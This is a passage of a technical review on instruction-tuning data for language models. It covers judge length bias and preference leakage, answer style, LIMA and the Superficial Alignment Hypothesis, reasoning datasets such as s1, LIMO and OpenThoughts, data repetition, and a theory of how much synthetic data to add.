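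| Trained on rewritten Alpaca | 1,397 | 76.99 |
| Trained on rewritten and selected Alpaca | 1,353 | 79.58 |
| Trained on rewritten WizardLM | 1,494 | 78.88 |
| Trained on rewritten and selected WizardLM | 1,583 | 83.48 |
| LIMA 7B | 1,624 | 41.29 |

Rewriting raised the Alpaca win rate by about 50 points but also made the answers three and a half times as long. Li and colleagues don't report length-controlled scores for these models, so we can't tell how many of the 50 points would remain.

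Length can't explain all the differences in win rate, because LIMA's answers were longer than any of the others and won only 41.29% of the time. The small gain from selection on Alpaca can't come from longer answers, since selection made them slightly shorter, though on WizardLM it made them about 6% longer. Zhao and colleagues also had ChatGPT rewrite their 1,000 longest Alpaca answers. The student's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 3.16% to 6.00% while its answers shortened from 1,810 characters to 1,732, so rewriting evidently changes something besides length that judges like.

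IFD did less well under the correction, since its AlpacaEval advantage over random choice disappeared in Fu and colleagues' length-controlled tests.

### Judges that favour related students

Judges may also reward a familiar style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge favours student models that learned from the judge itself or from a related model. Three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered the same 30,000 instructions. The researchers trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each teacher's answers, then had the teachers judge the students in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

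If WR(i, j) is the win rate that judge j gives to the student of teacher i, the preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{WR(i,i) - \text{AVG}(i,j)}{\text{AVG}(i,j)} + \frac{WR(j,j) - \text{AVG}(j,i)}{\text{AVG}(j,i)}\right]$$

AVG(i, j) is the average win rate that judges i and j give to the student of teacher i. Suppose each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other's student 40%. Each student then averages 50%, and its own teacher gives it 10 points more than that, so the score is 10/50, or 20%. If both judges gave the same verdicts, the score would be 0.

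| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral-7B students (%) | Qwen-2.5-14B students (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1 | 1.7 |

Judges' bias toward their own students is large in both pairs that include Gemini and almost absent between GPT-4o and Llama. This may be because GPT-4o and Llama write in similar ways or have similar preferences.

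The bias weakened as the relationship between judge and student became more distant. The score was 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 2.8% when the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged them. It also fell to 5.2% when the teachers only chose between pairs of existing answers and the students trained on those preferences. Mixing a teacher's answers with other data lowered the score roughly in proportion to the teacher's share of the data, with no safe threshold.

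The judges were bad at recognising their own students' answers, so deliberate favouritism is an unlikely explanation. Yet a small classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers then had another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style without changing their content. This lowered the bias score from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. Style explains part of the bias, and the rewriting may not have removed all the stylistic differences.

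The score measures disagreement between two judges, so it can't show which one is wrong. A separate test used human votes to identify wrong judgments. GPT-4 wrongly preferred answers from its related student models, such as Vicuna and Alpaca, 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly preferred answers from their rivals. A correction based on a held-out set of examples lowered the difference to 7.3 points. The test did not control for length, so part of the difference could be length bias.

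Preference leakage matters most when researchers compare data from different teachers, or original answers with rewritten ones. It should matter less when they compare a selected subset with a random one from the same pool, because the same teacher wrote both. In many of the early experiments, ChatGPT wrote the answers and GPT-4 judged the students. The low score for distantly related models suggests that leakage may have been modest in those experiments, although the older model was the judge in that test, not the teacher.

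### Consistent style in the training data

Style could also affect how well a student learns, apart from any effect on the judge. In *SCAR*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) propose that students learn better from answers with a consistent style. They distinguish the form of an answer, such as its sentence structure and layout, from how surprising its content is given the instruction. For example, when asked about sorting algorithms, GPT-3.5 always suggests standard ones such as merge sort, while people sometimes suggest unusual ones such as Stooge sort.

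The experiment began with human answers to 407 LIMA instructions and 944 programming questions. Three chat models each produced two new versions of every answer. For the "rewritten" version, the model kept the human answer's content but changed the wording. For the "own" version, it answered without seeing the human answer. The table shows how GPT-4 graded the correctness of a sample of the answers, and how well student models did after training on the answers. The spread is the standard deviation of the answers' perplexity, so a low value means the answers were similarly surprising.

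| Training answers | LIMA: correctness | LIMA: spread | LIMA: win rate (%) | Code: correctness | Code: problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.14 | 1.53 | 1.93 | 3.70 | 26.56 |
| GPT-3.5, rewritten | 4.00 | 1.52 | 3.64 | 3.70 | 29.82 |
| GPT-3.5, own | 4.16 | 0.64 | 5.67 | 3.45 | 31.00 |
| Llama 2 70B, rewritten | 4.11 | 1.45 | 3.96 | 3.54 | 29.82 |
| Llama 2 70B, own | 4.22 | 0.42 | 6.25 | 2.71 | 30.89 |
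| Llama 2 13B, rewritten | 3.89 | 1.19 | 3.77 | 2.68 | 26.61 |
| Llama 2 13B, own | 3.48 | 0.38 | 6.22 | 1.70 | 26.42 |

The win rates are length-controlled, so longer answers shouldn't explain the gains on LIMA. The smallest Llama model's answers had the lowest correctness grade, yet training on them produced one of the two best students. This fits the idea that consistency matters, but the judge, Llama 3 70B, comes from the same family as the Llama 2 teachers, so preference leakage could have raised those scores.

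The coding results don't depend on a judge, because a program runs the code. When GPT-3.5 rewrote the human answers, their correctness grade stayed at 3.70, but the share of problems the student model solved rose by 3.3 points. Better presentation can therefore improve what a student model learns, though it can't make up for bad content. The 13B model's answers were graded much less correct, and training on them gave no improvement over training on human answers.

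It is less clear that consistency is the cause. The chat models' answers were also more predictable on average than the human ones, and student models tend to learn well from answers to which they already assign high probability. To separate the two effects, researchers would need answers that are consistent but hard to predict.

The selection method, also called SCAR, trains a small model to rank the chat model's own answer above the rewritten one, and the rewritten one above the human one. It uses only pairs in which both answers pass a quality check. In the best case, training on 0.7% of a dataset chosen this way matched or beat training on the full dataset. The ranker scores each example separately, by how much the answer resembles those of a particular kind of chat model, so it doesn't measure how consistent the whole selection is. It could also favour model-written answers in a pool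 that includes human ones.

### Separating better teaching from judge bias

Longer answers plausibly teach more, because each answer token gives the student something to predict and a detailed explanation can show steps that a short answer leaves out. The GSM8K gains in Xia and colleagues' experiments support this, as does the win at matched length in the Mistral test. But the longest Alpaca answers had no clear advantage over highly graded ones on benchmarks with fixed answers, and longer answers did not help Qwen2.

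A direct test would keep the instructions the same and vary only the answers. One student model would train on short answers, another on longer answers with more substance, and a third on the short answers padded with repetition to match the longer ones in length. If the padded answers raised the win rate as much as the substantial ones, the judge would be rewarding length. The test should also include a second short-answer run, with enough extra instructions to match the total answer tokens in the other runs.

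The judge should also come from a different model family than the teacher, and its scores should be length-controlled. Length control can hide a real benefit of detail, so researchers would still need human votes and tests such as GSM8K, where length itself doesn't raise the score.

An easier control is to add a baseline trained on the longest answers in the pool, alongside the random baseline. Counting tokens takes almost no compute, so a score that beats random selection but not this baseline is hardly worth calculating.

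## How much data is enough: varying quality and quantity separately

When researchers swap one training set for another, they change more than answer length. A smaller set usually means less training, and a better one often contains a different mix of tasks. "Quality or quantity" therefore covers four different comparisons, and a result from one doesn't settle the others.

| Comparison | Main findings so far | What else tends to change |
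|---|---|---|
| A subset against its whole pool | AlpaGasus and IFD subsets beat all of Alpaca on judged answers, mostly with lower MMLU scores. RDS+ needed over a million examples to beat its pool of 5.8 million. | Number of training steps |
| A selected set against a random one of equal size | Selection usually won on Alpaca. On large mixed pools, most methods did no better than random choice. | Answer length, mix of tasks |
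| Growing amounts of data of one quality | Humpback's graded pairs kept helping up to 40,000 examples, while ungraded pairs did not. | Training steps, unless researchers fix them |
| Better data at one size | Rewriting Alpaca raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 27.75% to 76.99%. | Answer length, style |

Some experiments change quality and quantity together. When researchers add examples from the highest grade down, as in the tests of AlpaGasus's lower threshold and of the probes, average quality falls as the set grows.

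The number of training steps is the number of examples times the number of passes over them (epochs), divided by the batch size. If epochs and batch size stay the same, a tenth of the data means a tenth of the steps. A student trained on the smaller set can then perform worse because it trained too little, or better because the student trained on the full pool spent too long on poor answers.

### LIMA's 1,000 examples

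In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned a 65B LLaMA model on 1,000 examples. They took 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 stories from Reddit and 50 examples from Natural Instructions, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts but answers all in the style of a helpful assistant. From Stack Exchange, for example, they took only highly rated answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters that weren't in the first person.

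Across 300 prompts, crowd workers preferred LIMA's answer or saw no clear difference in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003. They tended to prefer LIMA to a 65B model trained on all of Alpaca, which has 52 times as many examples as LIMA's training set. But LIMA's training answers average about 685 tokens and Alpaca's 65.5, so Alpaca has only about five times as much answer text. The datasets also differ in almost every other way, so this comparison can't separate the effect of quality from that of quantity.

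Three smaller experiments come closer to varying quality and quantity separately. Zhou and colleagues trained 7B models on different data and had ChatGPT grade the models' answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

- To test variety, they compared 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples with 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. The Stack Exchange model did significantly better, though the two sites differ in more than variety.
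- To test quality, they compared the filtered Stack Exchange examples with 2,000 unfiltered ones. Filtering raised the grade by half a point. The filter also removed short answers, so part of the gain may come from length.
- To test amount, they kept doubling the filtered Stack Exchange set until it was 16 times as large. The grades did not improve.

The last experiment is the only one of the three that varies quantity while holding quality fixed. It covers one website and one measure, helpfulness on ordinary requests, so it doesn't show that other kinds of data would also stop helping. A small amount of a new kind of data did help LIMA, whose 1,000 training examples included no conversations. The model failed on 15 of 42 turns when the researchers chatted with it. After they added 30 conversations to the training set, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2%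 to 76.1%.

Zhou and colleagues explain their results with their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that tuning mainly teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough, because a format takes few examples to learn.

### Skills that keep improving with more data

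In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) argue that this is at best an oversimplification. They tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models of several sizes on growing numbers of examples and scored them on task-specific benchmarks instead of human preference. Performance in maths, coding, instruction following and multi-step question answering followed a power law, so each doubling of the data changed it by about the same factor. Further gains require more data as the dataset grows, but performance keeps improving beyond 1,000 examples.

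Agents that fix software need even more data. In *SWE-Master* (2026), training on 60,000 examples of multi-step work raised the share of test problems a model resolved from 6.2% to 57.8%. The gains began to level off only after about 48,000 examples. The model also took fewer turns per problem, about 94 instead of 115. Learning when to search a codebase and when to run a test seems to require far more examples than learning a polite tone.

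These results don't refute Zhou and colleagues outright, because a model could have an ability from pre-training and still need many examples to use it reliably. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) tries to make their claim precise in terms of how long a program must be to get a given level of performance out of a model. For SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B, it finds that post-training gives access to the same strong performance with much shorter programs. On this view, tuning made an already accessible ability much easier to reach. How many examples this takes is a separate question and seems to depend on the skill.

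### Reasoning from about 1,000 examples

Two projects in early 2025 got strong results in mathematical reasoning from about 1,000 examples each, although the skill had seemed to need a lot of data. Both used reasoning traces, long worked solutions in which a model tries approaches, checks its work and corrects mistakes before answering.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 59,029 questions, mostly mathematical, and had a Gemini model write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They removed examples with formatting faults, then questions that either of two Qwen models could solve. To choose 1,000 of the remaining 24,496, a program repeatedly picked a subject at random and then a question from it, favouring questions with long traces. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these 1,000 and compared it with models trained on other selections and on the full pool.

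| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 random examples | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 chosen only for variety of subject | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| 1,000 chosen by the full method | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Selection clearly helped on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, but its lead over random choice was only four of the test's 30 problems. On MATH-500, 1,000 randomly chosen examples gave most of the improvement. Muennighoff and colleagues say the full pool offers no substantial gain over their selection, but their 95% confidence interval for AIME is wide, running from 13 points worse to 20 points better for the full pool. Selection certainly saved compute, cutting training from 394 GPU-hours on the full pool to 7.

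A grader judged only 53.6% of the selected answers to be correct. The researchers kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning. "Quality" here therefore means hard questions and long, varied traces, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning in AlpaGasus.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) were stricter about answers. They began with tens of millions of maths problems, discarded those that a 7B maths model could solve in a few attempts, then kept only those on which much stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1, also failed often. For the final 817 problems, they collected solutions from people and models, removed those with wrong answers, and chose the ones with the clearest structure and the most frequent checks of their own working. They trained the same 32B Qwen model as Muennighoff and colleagues on these examples, and further copies on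 two large public datasets.

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 79.4 | 64.0 | 49.9 |
| NuminaMath, 100,000 examples | 6.5 | 59.2 | 40.6 | 32.3 |
| OpenThoughts, 114,000 examples | 50.2 | 80.6 | 80.5 | 58.3 |
| LIMO, 817 examples | 57.1 | 94.8 | 92.0 | 72.8 |

The NuminaMath result is weak evidence about the effect of quantity, since training on that data made the model worse. OpenThoughts is a fairer comparison because DeepSeek-R1 wrote long traces for it too, but its score seems low. On the three maths tests in the table, Ye and colleagues' OpenThoughts model averages 70.4 and their LIMO model 81.3. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports an average of 83.7 on the same tests for its own 32B model trained on that data. Differences in training or testing could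 therefore account for all of LIMO's lead in maths.

Ye and colleagues also varied quality at a fixed size, which is stronger evidence for their view. They sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five grades. The model trained on the best solutions beat the one trained on the worst by about 15 points on AIME and 12 on MATH-500. The worst solutions just listed a few steps, so the grades partly measure length and detail.

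In another test, they had DeepSeek-R1 solve 500 easy problems, 500 harder ones and 500 from past AIME exams, and trained a model on each set. Choosing the AIME problems raised the AIME 2024 score by 16 points, to 51.5%. Part of that gain came from practice for the same exam. But the model trained on them also did best on MATH-500, at 91.2%, even though only the other two sets came from the MATH dataset.

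LIMO's last experiment used the same 817 examples to train an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, which was pre-trained on less and poorer mathematical data. It scored 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH-500, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for Qwen2.5. Some of that gap existed before the tuning, but the result shows that 817 examples can't replace missing pre-training. LIMO's success therefore reflects Qwen2.5 as much as the data.

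### OpenThoughts and the gains from a million examples

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to find the best recipe for reasoning data, then scaled it up. Most of these experiments varied the quality of the data while keeping the quantity fixed. In each, they used a particular recipe to generate 31,600 examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them.

The source of the questions mattered most. The average score differed by 17.2 points between the best and worst sources of coding questions. Mixing sources for variety didn't help. A model trained on questions from the two best coding sources averaged 41.3, compared with 36.4 for one trained on the best sixteen. Keeping the questions that a model rated hardest, or that drew the longest responses, beat random choice by about 4 points in maths and 6 in coding. Choosing the better teacher, QwQ-32B, added roughly 2 to 3 points,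 although it was weaker than DeepSeek-R1 on several of the tests.

Filtering the answers did not help in maths. A model trained on answers that GPT had verified averaged 40.0, compared with 41.6 for one trained on an equal number of random answers. Doubling the data by using all 63,200 unfiltered answers raised the average only to 41.9. In a separate test on the earlier 114,000-example dataset, verification lowered the average of a 7B student by 3.1 points and raised that of a 32B student by 2.4. Removing wrong answers also tends to remove hard questions, which may hurt some students more than others.

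Doubling the 31,600 examples added nothing, but much larger increases helped. The final dataset, OpenThoughts3, has 850,000 maths, 250,000 coding and 100,000 science examples, with up to 16 answers to each question. The table shows the same 7B student before training, after 100,000 of these examples and after all 1.2 million.

| Test | Before | 100,000 | 1.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 54.3 | 69.0 |
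| AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 41.0 | 53.3 |
| MATH-500 | 70.6 | 89.0 | 90.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 23.7 | 51.0 | 53.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 33.0 | 43.7 | 64.5 |

The benefit of the extra 1.1 million examples was 1 point on MATH-500, which was already nearly saturated, but about 21 points in coding. Both runs made five passes over their data, so the larger one also involved about twelve times as much training.

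The base model mattered here too. When Guha and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 100,000 examples, its AIME 2024 score rose from 4.7% to 37.0%, still 17 points behind Qwen's. In coding, Llama caught up with Qwen, scoring 44.4%.

Guha and colleagues report that OpenThoughts3 also beat LIMO and s1.1, a later version of s1 with traces from DeepSeek-R1, when they trained the 7B Qwen model on each. Their training settings may have put the small datasets at a disadvantage. They made seven passes over a dataset of 1,000 examples in batches of 96, only about 73 updates, while LIMO's own recipe made 15 passes.

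Larger students also gain from more data. Muennighoff and colleagues report that a 32B model DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. Their own model, trained on 1,000 examples, scored 50.0%, or 56.7% when they made it think longer. On MATH-500, the two models scored within about two points of each other. Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether 1,000 examples could ever match the larger set.

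*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, concludes that the structure and quality of reasoning data matter more than its scale, and that fewer than 1,000 examples are often enough. That is a fair summary if "enough" means getting a well-prepared model to reason at length, but it is misleading for anyone who wants the best possible score on hard problems, where adding data still raised scores at a million examples.

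### New examples or more passes

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) varied the size of the dataset while giving every model the same number of updates. A model could see 51,200 reasoning examples once, 3,200 examples 16 times, or 400 examples 128 times. The table shows the average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA for three base models.

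| Examples | Passes | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 12,800 | 4 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 6,400 | 8 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 3,200 | 16 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 1,600 | 32 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Repetition more than doubled the accuracy of all three models. The gains stopped at about the point where a model could predict nearly every token of its training data, having memorised it. After that, Olmo's accuracy held steady while the two Qwen models' accuracy fell. The models' loss on unseen examples rose throughout, which is normally a sign of overfitting. Zhou and colleagues had noticed the same thing with LIMA, whose answers improved while its perplexity on held-out text rose, and they had to choose by hand when to stop training.

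Much of the improvement comes from the model learning to finish its answers. Olmo completed only 24% of its answers within the 30,000-token limit after one pass over 51,200 examples, but 89% after 32 passes over 1,600 examples. Unfinished answers get no credit for their reasoning, so the single-pass models may have been better at maths than their scores suggest.

New examples may still be useful. In a second experiment, Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo on maths solutions from a weak teacher model with 0.6 billion parameters and a stronger one with 8 billion. Comparing runs with the same number of passes shows the effect of quadrupling the dataset.

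| Passes | Examples | Weak teacher | Stronger teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 800 | 11.4 | 25.4 |
| 8 | 3,200 | 10.4 | 33.3 |
| 16 | 400 | 20.6 | 26.1 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 20.8 | 35.5 |
| 32 | 200 | 21.6 | 24.5 |
| 32 | 800 | 20.2 | 30.1 |

Quadrupling the number of examples raised accuracy by 6 to 9 points with the stronger teacher but made no real difference with the weak one. The value of more data therefore depended on its quality, much as it did with Humpback's graded and ungraded pairs.

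The quality of the data did not depend on correct final answers, however. Kopiczko and colleagues split the stronger teacher's solutions by whether the answer was right, and students trained on the wrong solutions did about as well as those trained on the correct ones. After 16 passes, they scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 37.3% for students trained on correct solutions. The researchers suggest that the wrong solutions come from harder problems. That would also explain why s1 could succeed with so many wrong answers, and why OpenThoughts gained nothing from removing them.

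### How much synthetic data to add

Developers can't tell from any of these experiments whether the next 1,000 synthetic examples will help. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection*, worked this out mathematically for a simple case, a linear model trained on real and synthetic data. The real answers contain random noise. The synthetic ones may contain extra noise and systematic errors, which all push the model in the same direction.

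They divide the inputs into directions, which are independent aspects of a problem that the target task may depend on. Under some simplifying assumptions, the benefit of synthetic data in one direction is

$$V = w\left[\sigma^2\,\frac{\mu}{1+\mu} \;-\; \tau^2\,\frac{\mu}{(1+\mu)^2} \;-\; \eta^2\left(\frac{\mu}{1+\mu}\right)^2\right]$$

Here μ is the amount of synthetic information relative to real information in that direction, and w is how much the task depends on that direction. σ² is the noise in the real answers, τ² is the extra noise in the synthetic ones, and η² measures the systematic error. The first term is the gain from extra information, which flattens out as μ grows. The other two are the losses from noise and systematic error.

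Suppose w and σ² are both 1 and the synthetic answers have no extra noise. The best amount then depends on the systematic error:

- If η² is 0.4, the benefit keeps rising with μ, so a developer should add as much as possible.
- If η² is 1, the benefit peaks at 0.25 when there is as much synthetic information as real. With unlimited synthetic data, it shrinks to nothing.
- If η² is 2, the best amount is a third of the real information. Beyond an equal amount, the synthetic data does harm.

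If the extra noise is also large enough, the best amount of synthetic data is zero. For example, when τ² is 2 and η² is 1, adding any synthetic data makes the model worse.

The formula shows why coverage alone can't determine how much data is enough. A method that uses only the inputs accounts for only the first term, which always grows, so it would add every example. Quality alone isn't enough either, because a perfect answer adds little in a direction that the existing data already covers well. An example's value also changes as the set grows, so a score assigned once, like a ChatGPT grade or an IFD score, can't fully capture it.

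When the real data doesn't cover some aspect of the task, which is when synthetic data seems most attractive, a developer can't tell from the synthetic answers alone whether they are right or consistently wrong. Checking them requires some correctly labelled real examples.

Ba and colleagues tested the theory by labelling real images with models of varying accuracy. As the labels got worse, the best number of images to add fell. An estimate based on a small set of correctly labelled images tracked that number closely, while the rule based only on inputs always resulted in adding the whole pool.

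Their selection method for language models, Training-Aware Target Coverage (TATC), uses two scores. One estimates how much a training step on the full example, including its answer, would lower the student's loss on a set of real problems. The other measures how much the question adds to what the selected data already covers. At each step, the method shortlists the examples with the largest estimated reduction in loss and picks the one that adds the most coverage. The shortlist grows as more examples are selected.

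They tested TATC on a 1.5B Qwen maths model that had already trained on 2,048 real GSM8K problems. The pool held 4,096 synthetic solutions, 65% of them verified as correct. With 128 selected examples, TATC scored 87.34% on 1,024 held-out problems. The next-best method, based on estimated training influence, scored 86.07%, and coverage alone scored 85.19%. With 512 examples, TATC and the influence-based method were level, but TATC's lead over coverage alone had grown to 2.99 points.

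The results support using the answer as well as the question, but the lead over the best competing method is only about 13 problems. TATC also requires a developer to set the number of examples in advance. The theory gives a best amount for the linear model, but the method doesn't yet estimate one for language models.

### The size of open post-training datasets

Developers of open models have mostly chosen large datasets. Tülu 3, released in 2024, has 939,000 examples. Kopiczko and colleagues put the tuning set for its successor, Olmo 3, at over 2 million examples, with two passes over the data. Guha and colleagues list 3.9 million examples for Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, which also went through reinforcement learning.

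Size alone doesn't determine the ranking. OpenThinker3-7B, which was trained on OpenThoughts3, averaged 55.3 on twelve tests, while the 8B Nemotron Nano averaged 53.2. Both the amount of data and the recipe changed between successive OpenThoughts datasets.

| Dataset | Examples | Checks on answers | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | Wrong answers removed | 12.7 | 31.8 |
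| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | Wrong answers removed, except in science | 25.3 | 44.1 |
| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | Only part of the data checked | 38.7 | 47.0 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | None | 53.3 | 53.7 |

The first two increases in size were roughly sevenfold and ninefold, and each came with a gain of about 13 points on AIME 2025. The last increase was only 20%, yet the score rose by 14.6 points. Better questions and a better teacher probably account for most of that final gain. The developers found those improvements by testing recipes on 31,600 examples at a time, but still chose to generate more than a million.
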